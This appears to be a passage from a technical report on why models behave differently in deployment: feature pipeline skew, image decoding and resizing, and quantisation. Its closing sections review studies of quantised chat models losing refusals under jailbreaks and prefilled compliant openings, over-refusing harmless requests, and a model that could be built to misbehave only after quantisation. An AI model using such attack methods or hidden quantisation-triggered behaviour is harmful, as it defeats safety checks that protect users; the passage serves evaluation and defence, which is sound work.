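DoorDash recomputed features to find out whether a new model did worse in production because of its pipeline or because customers' behaviour had changed. The team measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. The new model's AUC was 2.1% above the baseline in offline tests but 1.8% below it on live traffic in September, when its outputs were hidden from users. When the team rebuilt the new features for the same September traffic with the training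 code, the AUC was 2.05% above the baseline. Nearly all of the gap therefore came from the features, and hardly any from customers' behaviour.

### When the average hides the failure

Suppose the payment company tests its fraud model on 100,000 payments, and for 2% of them the lookup that counts the customer's recent purchases fails. The training code leaves the count blank, and the model has learned to rely on other features when the count is blank. The serving code fills in 0, which the model treats as a sign that the customer has stopped buying, so it misclassifies more of these payments than it would with a blank.

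| Purchase count | Payments | Errors in development | Errors in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | 98,000 | 2,940 (3%) | 2,940 (3%) |
| Missing | 2,000 | 200 (10%) | 400 (20%) |
| All payments | 100,000 | 3,140 (3.1%) | 3,340 (3.3%) |

Accuracy falls from 96.9% to 96.7%, and with this many payments the two environments easily pass an equivalence test with a margin of 1 percentage point. But the failure rate under missing data doubles, from 10% to 20%. If the robustness objective allows at most 12% errors when the count is missing, the model meets it in development but not in production. The change in the overall error rate equals the share of payments affected times the change in their error rate, here 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 percentage points. The failure rate under missing data could therefore rise from 10% to almost 60% while the overall rate rose by less than 1 point.

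The row-by-row comparison finds the fault because, in 2% of rows, the live system returned a value where the training code left a blank. The average difference may miss it, since many programs skip blanks when calculating differences.

A simple distance between distributions is the largest change in the share of any one value,

d = max |p_i - q_i|,

where p_i is the share of live requests with value i and q_i is the share in the recomputed data. If 30% of the recomputed counts are 0 and 2% are blank, the live figures will be 32% and none, so d is 0.02. An alarm set at 0.01 goes off, but one set at 0.05 does not. To protect a group that makes up 2% of requests, the threshold has to be below 0.02. This distance also tells the engineer which value changed. Baylor and colleagues advise against alarms based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure from information theory, because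 users can't easily tell from it what to repair.

A threshold of 0.01 is reasonable when both sets of values describe the same requests, since any difference must then come from the pipelines. It would be too strict for comparing today's requests with last month's training data, because customers' behaviour also changes. Baylor and colleagues saw people tire of frequent alerts and start ignoring them. In their experience loose thresholds catch most bugs, but they admit they may have missed subtler ones. The fault in the payment example is one of these subtler bugs, so it is safer to measure errors separately for requests with missing data. TFX supports this by computing results on chosen slices of the data.

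Comparing distributions can't replace the row-by-row check. If the live service mixed up which purchase count belonged to which customer, nearly every row could be wrong while the distribution stayed the same.

### Shared code and feature stores

Zinkevich's preferred remedy is to save the features that the live system serves and train the next model on them. The model then learns from the values it will receive, including the stale ones. YouTube's homepage team made this change and got better recommendations and simpler code. But a new feature has no history, so the team must wait for logs to build up before training on it. Training on logged features also preserves their faults. If an engineer later corrects the 0 that should have been a blank, the correction creates skew until the model is retrained.

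DoorDash wanted something quicker, so it built datasets with features two, three and four days old, picked the delay that best reproduced the live AUC, and trained on that. The gap between offline and live AUC fell from 4.3% to 0.76%. Some of that drop is expected, because the team chose the delay that made the two numbers agree. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't address leftover values, and they recommend logging new features in the long run.

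Sharing code between training and serving deals with duplicated logic. TFX packages the steps that transform raw inputs with the trained model, so the same steps run in both. A feature store goes further by letting engineers define each feature once, then calculating it for both a historical database used in training and a fast one used in production. The developers of Feast, an open-source feature store, say this eliminates training-serving skew.

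Large operators have found this more complicated in practice. Stripe's *Shepherd* describes how the payments company adapted Chronon for a fraud model with more than 200 features. Engineers write one definition, but different software runs it over stored and streaming data, and Stripe had to add support for Chronon's expressions to the streaming side. Stripe also built the delay of overnight features into its training data, and it still monitors whether the two sides agree. According to Chronon's documentation, full consistency is not always possible. Streaming values arrive milliseconds or seconds late, and features refreshed daily can be wrong for minutes or hours after midnight, so a daily average may hide model failures concentrated in those hours.

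A feature store also can't stop another team from changing the data it uses. Almeida recommends feature stores but expects some skew to remain, and regards monitoring as the only defence that scales when other teams own the sources. Ten companies attended Airbnb's *Chronon Summit* in March 2025, where participants named inconsistency between online and offline data as a common problem. Some of them may not have adopted a feature store, so this is better evidence that the problem persists in industry than that feature stores fail to fix it.

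Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety*, from October 2025, describes safeguards for models that make more than 15 million predictions a second at peak. Uber requires engineers to record missing values as missing instead of substituting a constant, and to fill them in the same way in training and serving, which would have prevented the fault in the payment example. Its monitoring continuously compares online and offline features, and basic data checks run on every model by default, so teams don't have to opt in. More than 75% of its critical online uses also had shadow testing, in which a new model processes live requests while users see only the old model's answers. Uber says that regressions that once went unnoticed for days are now found within hours, but it doesn't report how many still get through.

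Shadow testing covers only the disturbances that happen to occur while it runs, and the purchase lookup may not fail during that week. To test the payment company's objective for missing data, its engineers have to cut off the lookup themselves in pre-production and log what reaches the model. Blanking the purchase column in a test table instead would skip the code that turns a failed lookup into a 0 or a leftover value.

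## Image decoding and resizing that change between training and deployment

The bracket classifier's photographs also pass through a lot of code before they reach the model. The camera saves a compressed file, and a program decodes it into pixels, converts the colours, shrinks the image to the model's input size and rescales the pixel values. In development, this program is often a few lines of Python that call an image library such as Pillow. The computer beside the conveyor may not run Pillow, or may have a chip that decodes images faster, so an engineer rebuilds the steps with other software.

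### From file to model input

A JPEG file stores each small block of an image as the strengths of a set of wave patterns, which the decoder adds together to recover the block's pixels. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) points out that some libraries use a faster, less exact version of this calculation, so two decoders can return slightly different pixels for the same file.

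Many formats store brightness separately from colour, and the decoder has to convert these into red, green and blue. *SysNoise* (2023), a later and larger benchmark, gives a standard conversion formula in decimals and an approximation in whole numbers. For a grey pixel with a stored brightness of 86, the decimal formula gives

1.164383 × (86 - 16) = 81.507,

which rounds to 82. The approximation gives

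(298 × (86 - 16) + 128)/256 = 81.98,

and the computer drops the fraction, leaving 81.

Resizing can change pixels far more. The nearest-neighbour method, for example, gives each new pixel the value of the closest original pixel. When it halves a row of six pixels that alternate between white and black, the centre of each new pixel falls exactly between two old ones. The library OpenCV keeps the first of each pair and returns three white pixels, while Pillow keeps the second and returns three black ones. Wang and colleagues got this reversal with a 6 × 6 test image. Both results are valid because the method doesn't specify how to break ties. Libraries can also use the same name for methods that work differently. When shrinking an image, Pillow's "bilinear" method averages over a wider area, while OpenCV's uses only four original pixels for each new pixel and skips the rest.

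The last step is normalisation. Some models are trained on pixel values between -1 and 1, others on values between 0 and 1. If the code supplies the second range to a model trained on the first, black becomes 0, which was mid-grey in training, and the whole picture is washed out. *ML-EXray* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) measured how much accuracy several image classifiers on phones lost from this and similar mistakes, none of which produces an error message. The wrong range lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, swapping the red and blue channels by 7 to 19, a 90-degree rotation by 21 to 39, and a different resizing method by 1 to 3.

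### What a change of library costs

Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-S, a set of copies of the standard ImageNet photographs that differ only in the software that decoded or resized them. They tested 13 trained classifiers from three families, ResNet, MobileNetV2 and RegNetX. Switching the decoder between OpenCV, Pillow and FFmpeg changed each model's accuracy by at most 0.04 points. Resizing had a larger effect, with a gap of 1.2 to 2.0 points between each model's best and worst accuracy across nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing, each tested in both Pillow and OpenCV.

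A fourth decoder, Nvidia's DALI, gave scores 0.7 to 2.0 points higher than the other three. This is puzzling because Wang and colleagues describe the models as trained with Pillow. However, the DALI scores for all four MobileNetV2 models match, to two decimals, the accuracies that *SysNoise* reports for models trained with DALI. The gap is therefore probably the accuracy lost by switching away from the training pipeline, and it may come from DALI's resizing as well as its decoding. The other decoders may not be interchangeable either. In a separate experiment by Wang and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained on images decoded by Pillow lost 1.1 points when FFmpeg decoded the test images.

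*SysNoise* tests 26 image classifiers, five object detectors and three segmentation models, which label every pixel. It also tests seven sizes of a language model, varying only numerical precision. Each image model had one fixed training pipeline, and *SysNoise* then changed one step at a time, using four decoders and up to 11 resizing methods. The table gives the range across models of how far scores fell, in points on each task's usual 100-point scale.

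| Step changed | Classification | Detection | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder, average | 0.1 to 2.0 | 0.02 or less | Under 0.01 |
| Resizing, average | 0.2 to 4.0 | 0.4 to 1.1 | Under 0.05 |
| Resizing, worst method | 0.7 to 9.3 | 1.1 to 3.2 | Under 0.1 |
| Colour conversion | 0.05 to 1.2 | 0.1 to 0.4 | Under 0.05 |
| Rounding in pooling layers | 0.8 to 2.7 | 2.5 to 3.1 | 4.0 to 4.7 |
| Enlarging inside the model | Not tested | 0.4 to 1.7 | 2.7 to 3.9 |
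| Calculating the final boxes | Not tested | 2.2 to 3.4 | Not tested |
| Combined | 2.3 to 10.0 | 3.5 to 10.7 | 2.9 to 5.1 |

Some of the largest losses come from trivial choices inside or after the model. A pooling layer shrinks a grid of intermediate values by keeping the largest value in each small window. For a grid of width W, windows of width K, padding P and step S, the output width is

(W - K + 2P)/S + 1,

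with the division rounded to a whole number. An early layer of ResNet has W = 112, K = 3, P = 1 and S = 2, so the division gives 55.5. Software that rounds down produces 56 columns and software that rounds up produces 57. In detection, the 2.2 to 3.4 points depend on whether the software adds 1 when it calculates the edges of a box.

The combined figures are close to a worst case because the testers combined the most harmful options, including lower number precision. The 10-point loss in classification came from a tiny model for microcontrollers, and a single resizing method accounts for 9.3 of those points. Larger models in the same family usually lost less. Still, a ResNet-50 with all the changes fell from 76.4% to 72.4%, below the 73.6% that the smaller ResNet-34 scores in its own training pipeline. A team that chooses the larger model could therefore lose its accuracy advantage in deployment.

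### Why the usual defences helped little

Data augmentation means training on deliberately altered images. None of the augmentation methods that *SysNoise* tested on a ResNet-50 helped with every kind of change. The methods made the model less sensitive to the decoder and to pooling, but more sensitive to resizing and number precision. Adversarial training, which trains on images altered to fool the model, increased the losses for four of the five kinds of change.

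*SysNoise* concludes that these disturbances differ from both natural and adversarial noise, but this mostly describes the result without explaining it. One likely reason is that training code usually augments images after loading them. However much blur or colour shift it adds, every image has already gone through the same decoder and resizer, so the model never learns that these can vary.

The evidence on adversarial training is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that it narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst resizing methods from 5.0 points for an ordinary ResNet-50 to 1.6 points for one trained against changes of up to 4 steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. But accuracy with the default method fell from 75.6% to 62.5%, and most of the narrowing came from this loss of accuracy.

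Adapting the model during use did more harm. A method called TENT keeps adjusting a model to make its predictions on incoming images more confident. With TENT, the ResNet-50's average loss from a change of decoder rose from 1.0 to 4.8 points. *SysNoise* suggests that the shift in the images is too small for the method to correct, so the adjustments do more damage than the shift.

Both benchmarks recommend mixed training, in which the code picks a decoder or resizer at random as it loads images for each training step. The results for a ResNet-50 trained with six resizers were:

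| Resizer in testing | Trained with Pillow bilinear only | Trained with the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.6% | 76.2% |
| Pillow bicubic | 76.5% | 76.3% |
| Pillow nearest | 72.2% | 75.9% |
| OpenCV bilinear | 75.3% | 76.4% |
| OpenCV bicubic | 74.1% | 76.3% |
| OpenCV nearest | 72.1% | 75.8% |

Mixed training lowers the score by 0.4 points with the original resizer and raises it by up to 3.7 points with the others. The team also has to retrain the model and have every library available during training. The experiment used the same six resizers for training and testing, so it doesn't show whether the model would work well with a seventh. If the production resizer is known in advance, training with that one is simpler. A model trained and tested with OpenCV bilinear scored 76.7%, slightly better than the mix. Mixed training makes more sense for a model that will run on many devices.

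### The same model on different phones

On phones, the camera's own processing can also change the image. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* reports 14% to 17% disagreement between devices. Cidon and colleagues put five phones in a dark room, had them photograph the same pictures on a screen, and ran one classifier on the photos. Accuracy was between 59% and 64% for every phone, so it didn't reveal the disagreement. They therefore measure instability, the share of pictures that the classifier gets right from at least one phone and wrong from another.

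They then varied one step at a time. Saving the same raw photographs at three JPEG qualities changed accuracy by only half a percentage point, but 7.6% of the photographs were classified correctly at one quality and incorrectly at another. That share was 9.7% across four file formats, and 14.1% when two different programs processed the raw sensor data, as a stand-in for two phones' image chips.

By contrast, five phones with different processors showed only 0.64% disagreement on identical files, and even that came from decoding. Cidon and colleagues compared hashes, short codes that change if any pixel changes, and found that two of the phones had loaded different pixels from the same JPEG files. The disagreement vanished with PNG files, which lose nothing in compression.

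To reduce instability, they trained the classifier on pairs of images, an original x and an altered version x', with the loss

L = L0(x) + α × Ls(x, x').

L0 is the ordinary classification error, Ls measures how differently the model responds to the two versions, and α sets the weight given to Ls. Ordinary retraining on Samsung photographs left 7.2% instability between a Samsung phone and an iPhone. Adding matched iPhone photographs and Ls reduced it to 3.9%, or to 4.2% with only ten iPhone photographs per class. A factory that replaces its camera could probably take ten photographs of each kind of bracket.

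### Vision-language models

The models in those studies are small by current standards. Newer vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images, are more capable but still sensitive to resampling, the recalculation of pixels that resizing involves. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 of them under 133 distortion settings. On a general test of image understanding, strongly reduced brightness lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, while a mild "glass blur", which shuffles nearby pixels, lowered them by 8.1. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling and geometric warping. These distortions were deliberate and much stronger than the difference between two libraries, so the results show where the models are weak but not how much a port would lower their scores.

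*Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (Feng, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on the same images at four JPEG settings, a change people can hardly see. The models' ranking changed considerably on a task that asks which of two marked points is nearer the camera, but only one pair swapped places on a more conventional test. The depth task has only about 100 questions, so two or three changed answers can reorder models with similar scores. Even so, inspecting for hairline cracks is more like the depth task than like answering general questions about a picture.

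Image processing affects recognition most when it correlates with the correct class. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, studied 47 image encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers for other models to use. A simple classifier given only those numbers could often identify how strongly an image had been compressed, with over 80% accuracy for some encoders. When all the reference images had one processing setting and the test image had another, recognition usually got only slightly worse, and the choice of resizing method mostly had little effect. For some encoders, recognition got much worse when the test image had the same compression setting as images of the wrong class but a different one from images of the right class. If the bracket factory photographed its defective examples with an old camera and its sound ones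 with a new camera, the classifier might learn to recognise the camera instead of the defect, and the problem would show up only when one camera photographed everything.

Resizing can also remove the evidence altogether. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) found that bicubic halving exactly cancelled a multiple of the pattern 1, -3, 3, -1 added to four neighbouring columns of pixels in the right position. They used this to make pairs of images with different correct answers, such as two marks in one and three in the other, that reached the model as identical numbers, so no further reasoning by the model could tell them apart. With Lanczos, another common method, no such pattern fits within the range of pixel values at that ratio. A real crack is very unlikely to have exactly this shape, and Cakiroglu and colleagues did not measure how often natural errors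 arise this way. But people label photographs at full resolution, so a label can depend on a detail that the production resizer removes.

### Finding the first difference

A drop in accuracy doesn't reveal which step caused it. The method in *ML-EXray* is to save the intermediate values on the device, run the same input through a trusted reference implementation, and compare the two step by step. For each layer of the model, Qiu and colleagues calculate

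error = √(mean squared difference)/(largest value - smallest value).

Dividing by the range makes layers with large and small values comparable. The engineer looks for the first point where the error jumps. If the model's input already differs, the fault is in decoding, resizing or another preparation step. In one case the inputs agreed and the error jumped at the second layer, which led Qiu and colleagues to a bug in the phone's optimised code for that type of layer. Basic logging added at most 3 milliseconds per image, but saving every layer took between 14 and over 100 seconds, so engineers do that offline. The method needs a correct reference, but the people who port a model often don't know how its developers prepared the images.

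*Meganeura* (2026), which presents software for running models on varied graphics chips, compared how a workstation and a virtual-reality headset processed the same image and found relative differences of about 0.001 or less at three successive stages. *Input-Adaptive Gating of a Dehazing Front-End for On-Device Perception in Smoke-Obscured Environments* (2026) replaced a resizing operation that its Raspberry Pi could not run and confirmed that the old and new versions gave identical outputs.

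*Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (2026) reports that a model that compares images of buildings before and after damage lost 3.24 points when its developers moved it to a small Nvidia computer. Their other models lost less than 0.4 points on the same machine in the same number format. Only the model with the larger loss resampled its intermediate values to align the two images, so the developers suspect that its original and deployed versions follow different resampling conventions, such as whether coordinates refer to the corners or the centres of cells. They had not yet fixed the fault. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) reports that the compressed export of a waste detector detected nothing, and its developers could not say whether image preparation, number precision or the device's software caused the failure.

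### Adding the pipeline to the objective

Suppose the bracket factory's robustness objectives cover dim light, blur and sensor noise. Engineers commonly apply such disturbances after the development code has loaded the image, so every test photograph goes through the development decoder and resizer. The classifier could pass all three tests and still fail on the production line because the factory's software decodes or resizes images differently. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, replacing Pillow's bilinear resizing with OpenCV's lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on undisturbed photographs by 1.2 points, which exceeds the factory's 1-point equivalence margin.

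Muthu argues that the input pipeline should count as part of the environment the model runs in. For the factory, this means darkening or blurring the photographs first, then saving them in the camera's file format and loading them with the production code. If the production software isn't settled, the team can list the decoder, the resizer and the compression quality as perturbations, each with its own limit. It should also test these changes combined with dim light and blur. ImageNet-S and *SysNoise* changed the pipeline only for clean photographs, and in *SysNoise* the losses from several changes sometimes overlapped and sometimes reinforced each other, so the team can't find the combined loss by adding the separate ones.

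## Quantised models: does robustness survive lower precision?

Even when the pixels match exactly, quantisation may leave the production model with different numbers from the one engineers tested. Quantisation means storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. The bracket factory's workstation might store each parameter in 32 bits, while the small computer beside the conveyor has room for only 4 bits per parameter. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so quantisation changes the numbers far more than moving the model between processors does.

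### Rounding four weights to 4 bits

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *RobustMQ*, write the usual operation as

q = round(r/S) - Z and r' = S × (q + Z).

Here r is the original number, q is the integer the computer stores, and r' is the number it recovers. S is a scale and Z is an offset. With 4 bits, q ranges from -8 to 7. This example uses four weights (parameters that multiply a model's inputs), with Z = 0 and S = 0.1 so that the largest weight becomes 7.

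| Original weight | Divided by 0.1 | Stored integer | Recovered weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| -0.36 | -3.6 | -4 | -0.4 | -0.04 |
| 0.14 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.1 | -0.04 |
| -0.27 | -2.7 | -3 | -0.3 | -0.03 |

Suppose these weights form the last step of the bracket classifier. This step multiplies each of four measurements of the photograph by its weight, adds the results, and calls the bracket defective if the total is above 0. In normal light, a cracked bracket gives the measurements 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The total is 0.482 with the original weights and 0.430 with the quantised weights, so both versions catch the crack.

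Dim light then lowers the first measurement, the contrast of the crack, to 0.35. The original total falls to 0.027, still above 0, but the quantised total is -0.025, so the quantised model passes the cracked bracket as sound. Rounding lowered the total by 0.052 in both cases, but it changed the verdict only in dim light, which had already brought the bracket close to the decision boundary.

In a real model, the rounding errors partly cancel because some raise the sum and others lower it, which is why 4-bit models can work. But a robustness test deliberately moves inputs towards the decision boundary, where even a small remaining error can change the prediction. A quantised model can therefore match the original on clean photographs and still miss its robustness objective.

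### Image models: attacks and natural corruption

Xiao and colleagues quantised four image classifiers to 8, 6, 4 and 2 bits by three methods, all of which train the model further so that it can adapt to the rounding. Twelve of the 48 combinations failed to train, nine of them at 2 bits. The team tested the rest on images that an attacker had altered with full knowledge of the model, on 15 natural corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, and on changes of decoder and resizer. These are the results for ResNet50 with LSQ, the only method that worked on that model at every width:

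| Images | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 76.6% | 77.5% | 77.0% | 69.8% |
| One standard attack (PGD), weakest setting | 25.3% | 28.0% | 37.8% | 48.3% |
| All attacks, weakest setting | 3.0% | 3.5% | 7.2% | 11.1% |
| Natural corruptions, average | 40.4% | 40.1% | 39.5% | 29.6% |

The model was more accurate under attack at lower precision, but less accurate under natural corruption. Xiao and colleagues suggest that quantisation offers some defence against attackers, but the benefit is small. The attacker in the PGD row could change each pixel by at most half a step on the 0-to-255 scale, and stronger attacks reduced accuracy to almost zero at every precision.

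Some of the benefit may also come from a weaker attack rather than a stronger model. PGD calculates which way to nudge each pixel, and rounding turns the model's smooth response into steps, which can make that calculation inaccurate. At 2 bits, 48.3% of images survived PGD, but only 11.1% survived every attack in the set.

Whether a 4-bit model is robust enough to natural corruption depends on the objective. Accuracy on corrupted images fell by 0.9 points, within a 1-point margin, but the gap in accuracy between undisturbed and corrupted images grew by 1.2 points, from 36.3 to 37.5, which is outside that margin. Stability fell more. When a disturbance changed gradually over a sequence of images, the label switched between neighbouring frames 7.2% of the time at 32 bits, 11.1% at 4 bits and 20.7% at 2 bits. Smaller models can also lose more accuracy. MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones,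 lost 3.5 points on corrupted images at 4 bits with one of the methods.

The results for decoders and resizers are harder to interpret. ResNet50's accuracy varied about three times as much across them at 8 bits as at 32, and Xiao and colleagues attribute this to quantisation. But the variation was no greater at 4 bits than at 8, which is odd if lower precision was the cause. The further training may instead have made the models dependent on one resizer, as ordinary training does. Separating the two effects would require a 32-bit model given the same further training, which would also be a useful control for the other comparisons.

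### Equal accuracy, different answers

Developers usually quantise language models without further training, by rounding the finished model's weights. Some methods use sample text, called calibration data, to choose the rounded values.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models with their quantised versions. In the main comparison, which covered six quantisation schemes and seven tests, accuracy changed by at most 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Singh's survey of published results, described earlier, found the same pattern.

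Dutta and colleagues use the top margin, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices, to explain why rounding corrects about as many answers as it spoils. For Llama 2 70B on the knowledge test MMLU, the margin averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so wrong answers were closer to switching to another option. One 4-bit scheme changed 13.2% of the wrong answers and only 5.0% of the right ones. Some of the changed wrong answers became correct, which made up for the right answers that were lost.

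Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, found the same link with uncertainty in 50 quantised versions of ten models. Answers that the original model gave with high uncertainty changed 10% to 20% of the time, while confident ones changed less than 2% of the time on most tests. When they trained a model to be less certain before quantising it, more answers changed, which suggests that uncertainty is a cause of the changes. Earlier work reviewed in *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) also found that 4-bit quantisation did the most damage where the original model had little confidence.

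Hua and colleagues' study of social bias shows how an average can hide harm to a group. On two multiple-choice tests, 13% to 14% of answers switched between biased and unbiased with no significant change in the overall score. Across the quantised versions of one model, Qwen 2.5 14B, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3 points and biased answers about men rose by 7.

Perplexity, a common check on quantised models, can miss these changes too. It measures how well a model predicts a sample of text, using the average log probability the model gave to the actual words. If rounding raises some of these log probabilities and lowers others by similar amounts, the average stays about the same. Dutta and colleagues recommend comparing the quantised model directly with the original, using either the share of answers that changed or the Kullback-Leibler divergence. On MMLU, the two measures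 ranked the quantised models almost identically.

Using 8 bits usually changes a model's behaviour less than using 4. In the bias tests, simple 8-bit rounding of the weights significantly changed 2% of the overall scores, against 9% to 13% for the 4-bit methods. But using more bits doesn't guarantee smaller changes. Dutta and colleagues also tested SmoothQuant, which stores both the weights and the intermediate results in 8 bits. It changed 36.4% of Yi-34B's correct answers, while a 4-bit method that quantised only the weights changed 3.4%.

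### Refusal, manipulation and truthfulness

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and many people run 4-bit copies that somebody else made. An objective for such a copy could limit how far its refusal rate may fall, both on plain harmful requests and on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals.

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 combinations of model and number format, covering six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, text quality improved or fell by no more than 2 points, while refusals fell by at least 10 points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 made with AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods that use calibration data. In the worst case, a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, the quality score rose by 8.5 points and refusals fell by 68. A team that tested safety only after a drop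 in quality would have released this model. Another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, changed refusals by less than 3 points in all six models, as judged by a language model.

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, reach a more reassuring conclusion from about 322,000 responses by nine models. Quantising to 4 bits with AWQ did not increase the attack success rate for seven of the nine. The clearest harm was to SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest model, whose attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. They found that temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, was a larger risk because high temperatures made vulnerable models' decisions much less stable.

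A lower success rate for attackers is not always an improvement. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) gave 400 jailbreaks to Llama 3.2 3B and to a 4-bit version of it. The original complied with 45.0% and the 4-bit version with 34.8%. But the 4-bit version's refusal rate on harmless requests written in the same style was also 5.7 percentage points higher, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

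Kaya also began the reply to each of 562 harmful requests with the first eight tokens (words or pieces of words) of a compliant answer. Qwen2.5-3B went on to produce harmful content 18.0% of the time at full precision and 24.2% at 4 bits. Llama 3.2 3B showed no change in this test, and a third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

Servers can also leave the weights alone and quantise the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for the text so far. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, measured the effects in 11 models of up to 72 billion parameters. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. They found no bit width that was safe for every model. The cache's precision is set in the serving software, so comparing model files won't reveal it.

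Quantisation damages truthfulness mostly below 4 bits. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell if simple statements were true. Llama 3.1 8B was right 97.2% of the time at 16 bits, 95.1% and 96.8% with two 4-bit methods, and 85.1% and 68.5% in two 2-bit versions. On statements containing "not", one 2-bit version scored 49.4%, about the same as guessing, and the other scored 92.0%. There were exceptions. On statements joined by "and", 4-bit AWQ lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B from 91.8% to 73.7%, while 4-bit GPTQ slightly raised it.

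Fu and colleagues warn that misleading prompts, such as an instruction to act as an assistant that always lies, can easily make quantised models give false answers. But in their experiments the same prompts had the same effect on full-precision models, so this weakness can't be attributed to quantisation.

### Why the studies disagree

The quantisation method explains part of the disagreement, but its effect depends on the model. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) tested three 4-bit methods on two models, using 1,067 questions that invite unsafe answers. The table gives the share of safe answers.

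| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QUIP# | 84.4% | 79.5% |

QUIK was the safest method for Llama but the least safe for Mistral, so testing only one of these models would have led to the wrong choice of method for the other.

The choice of test matters at least as much. On an older, easier set of questions, AWQ appeared to reduce Llama's safety by 0.6 points instead of 3.6. Kharinaev and colleagues also gave a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge to a version of Llama whose tendency to refuse had been deliberately removed. It scored 73.9%, the same as the ordinary Llama, so a study that relied on this test could miss a complete loss of refusals.

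Results also depend on how replies are scored. For one of Kadadekar's models, refusal rates differed by 65 points between a rule that looks for typical refusal phrases and a language model acting as judge. In Kaya's test with the inserted openings, harmful replies from Qwen2.5-3B rose by 6.2 points according to the judge's labels and by 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4) according to Kaya's own. Many replies reached the length limit just as they began to comply, and Kaya counted these as harmful while the judge usually didn't.

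Even tests of the same model and method can give opposite results. GPTQ made Llama 3.2 3B refuse 21 points less often in Kadadekar's tests, but comply 5 points less often in Kaya's. Kadadekar used plain harmful requests and Kaya used jailbreaks, but their judges and software also differed, so we can't tell which difference was responsible.

Kaya tested whether the size of the rounding error or its exact pattern changes refusals. The quantised model has weights W + E, where W is the original weights and E is the rounding error. Kaya built a model with weights W - E, which reverses the sign of every error, and six more with errors of the same size in a shuffled or random pattern.

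The six shifted harmful replies in both directions and averaged close to zero, at +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and -1.1 for Llama 3.2 3B. Reversing the errors moved each model the opposite way from real quantisation, though neither shift was significant by itself. (In the bracket example, reversing the errors would raise the total by 0.052 instead of lowering it.) With half the real error, Llama's rate of complying with jailbreaks was already 5.8 points lower, while its predictions of ordinary text had barely changed.

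Each quantising program introduces its own pattern of errors, so two audits of the same model at 4-bit precision can disagree and both be right. This is the best explanation so far for the conflicting results, but the evidence for it is only two shifts in two small models. For Llama, the shuffled errors alone produced almost half the real shift on average, so the exact pattern may not be the whole cause.

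Other research suggests that quantisation methods have more in common. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* that the errors of different 3-bit and 4-bit methods tend to occur on the same pieces of text, with an average correlation of 0.82. Both results could hold if the model largely determines which inputs are fragile, while the exact rounding determines whether it refuses a borderline request.

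There is less evidence about the effect of calibration data, the data used in quantisation. *Q-resafe* (2025) varies it from ordinary tasks to harmful instructions with harmful replies, because the choice could itself weaken a model's safety. Calibration data can't explain Kaya's two main shifts, since the 4-bit method behind them doesn't use any.

### Comparing the original with the release candidate

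Somebody can also prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly only after quantisation. Tests on the original can't detect this, and they can't detect accidental shifts either, so the team has to test the exact version that it will release. Kaya's study is a good model for the comparison, with a few additions for production:

1. Freeze the release candidate. Record the model file, the quantising program and its settings, any calibration data, the precision of the cache and the serving software. A change to any of these makes a new candidate.
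2. Choose the objectives, inputs and equivalence margins before looking at results. For the brackets, include dim, blurred and noisy photographs as well as clean ones. For a chat model, include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests that resemble them, and report important groups separately.
3. Measure the background noise. Run the original twice, and run an 8-bit version as well if there is one.
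4. Give the same inputs to the original and the candidate, with production settings. If the model chooses words at random, collect several replies to each prompt.
5. Score both versions in the same way. For written replies, have people label the pairs on which the automatic judge's verdict changed, plus a random sample of the rest, without knowing which version wrote which reply.
6. For each objective, apply the equivalence test to the difference in failure rates, and check the candidate against any absolute limit. Report the share of changed verdicts next to the difference.

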